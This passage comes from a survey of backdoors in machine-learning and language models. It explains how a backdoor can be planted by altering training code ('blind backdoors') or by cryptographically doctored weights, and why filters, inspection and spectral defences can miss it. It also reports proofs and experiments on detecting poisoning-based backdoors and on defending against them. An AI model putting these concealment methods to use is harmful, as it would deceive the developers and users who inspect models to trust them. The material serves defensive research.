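A filter could find almost nothing suspicious in any single example from Draganov and colleagues' short answers favouring Ronald Reagan or Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. The effect appeared only after training, so the finished model is the more promising place to look. But in Draganov and colleagues' audits, direct questions worked much better on models with an unconditional bias than on backdoored ones.

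Most of the scanners above would work poorly on such models. Extracting memorised poison helps only if the poisoned examples contain the trigger, and Khilar's statistic detects individual tokens. Comparison with a second model seems better suited, because it does not require a particular phrase and can detect a whole topic. Nobody has yet reported trying it on these datasets.

A developer who finds unwanted behaviour by inspecting the trained model can use influence methods to look for the training examples responsible for a bad answer, or discard everything from a suspect source. The other option is to train several models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, which provides guarantees that hold whatever the poisoned examples look like.

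### A backdoor planted through code or weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the attacker alters the part of a training program that computes the loss. As the model trains, the altered code copies the current examples, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and includes them in the loss. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. Because the poisoned copies exist only briefly in the computer's memory, a filter that examines the stored dataset cannot find them.

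Inspecting the model can work in principle, because the model contains the backdoor. But the attacker can add another term to the loss that penalises whatever an inspection would look for, and the paper describes ways to evade every type of defence it considers. Reviewing the code is a more direct check. At the time, three of the most popular open-source training libraries tested only whether the loss had the right shape, not whether its value was correct.

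### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection, known or not yet invented, will detect. An inspection is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

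Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier and gives the attacker's answer. An inspector who can only query the model cannot efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original. This works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the network's weights might still notice the signature check.

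The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a narrower class of models. These classifiers compute many features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where the vector g and the number b are random, and then add the features up with trained weights. The sign of the total decides the class. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Each g looks like an ordinary random vector, but its product with a secret vector k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the classification.

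To detect this, an inspector would have to distinguish the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones without knowing k, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Solving it efficiently would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Looking for extra variance does not help, because the values along k are irregular in their fine spacing, not in how widely they spread. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a small hidden group of points, all connected to each other, in a large random graph.

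Both constructions work without poisoned data. The attacker instead needs control of the model's structure or of the random numbers used in training, which someone who only contributes examples does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues think, but have not proved, that a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably not meet their strong definition of undetectability. They cite the success of spectral defences. Their second construction also keeps its random features fixed after initialization, whereas most neural networks adjust all their layers during training. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive training that changes every layer.

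A client can defend against a possible backdoor without detecting it. The client can supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with them. The client can also apply randomized smoothing to each input, which works if the client knows roughly how much the backdoor has to change an input.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who relies only on poisoned labels cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn. The trigger rule decides which inputs count as triggers. If the attacker can convey it only through the labels of training examples, then training the model amounts to learning the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn it too.

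Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, neither set of models did better than guessing.

The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised with a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has inputs already sorted into triggers and non-triggers, which most defenders lack. In one experiment, Kaneko generated these inputs by giving an existing trigger-reconstruction method the backdoored model and the response the attacker wanted. They were enough to recover the rule when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but usually not when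 it required ten.
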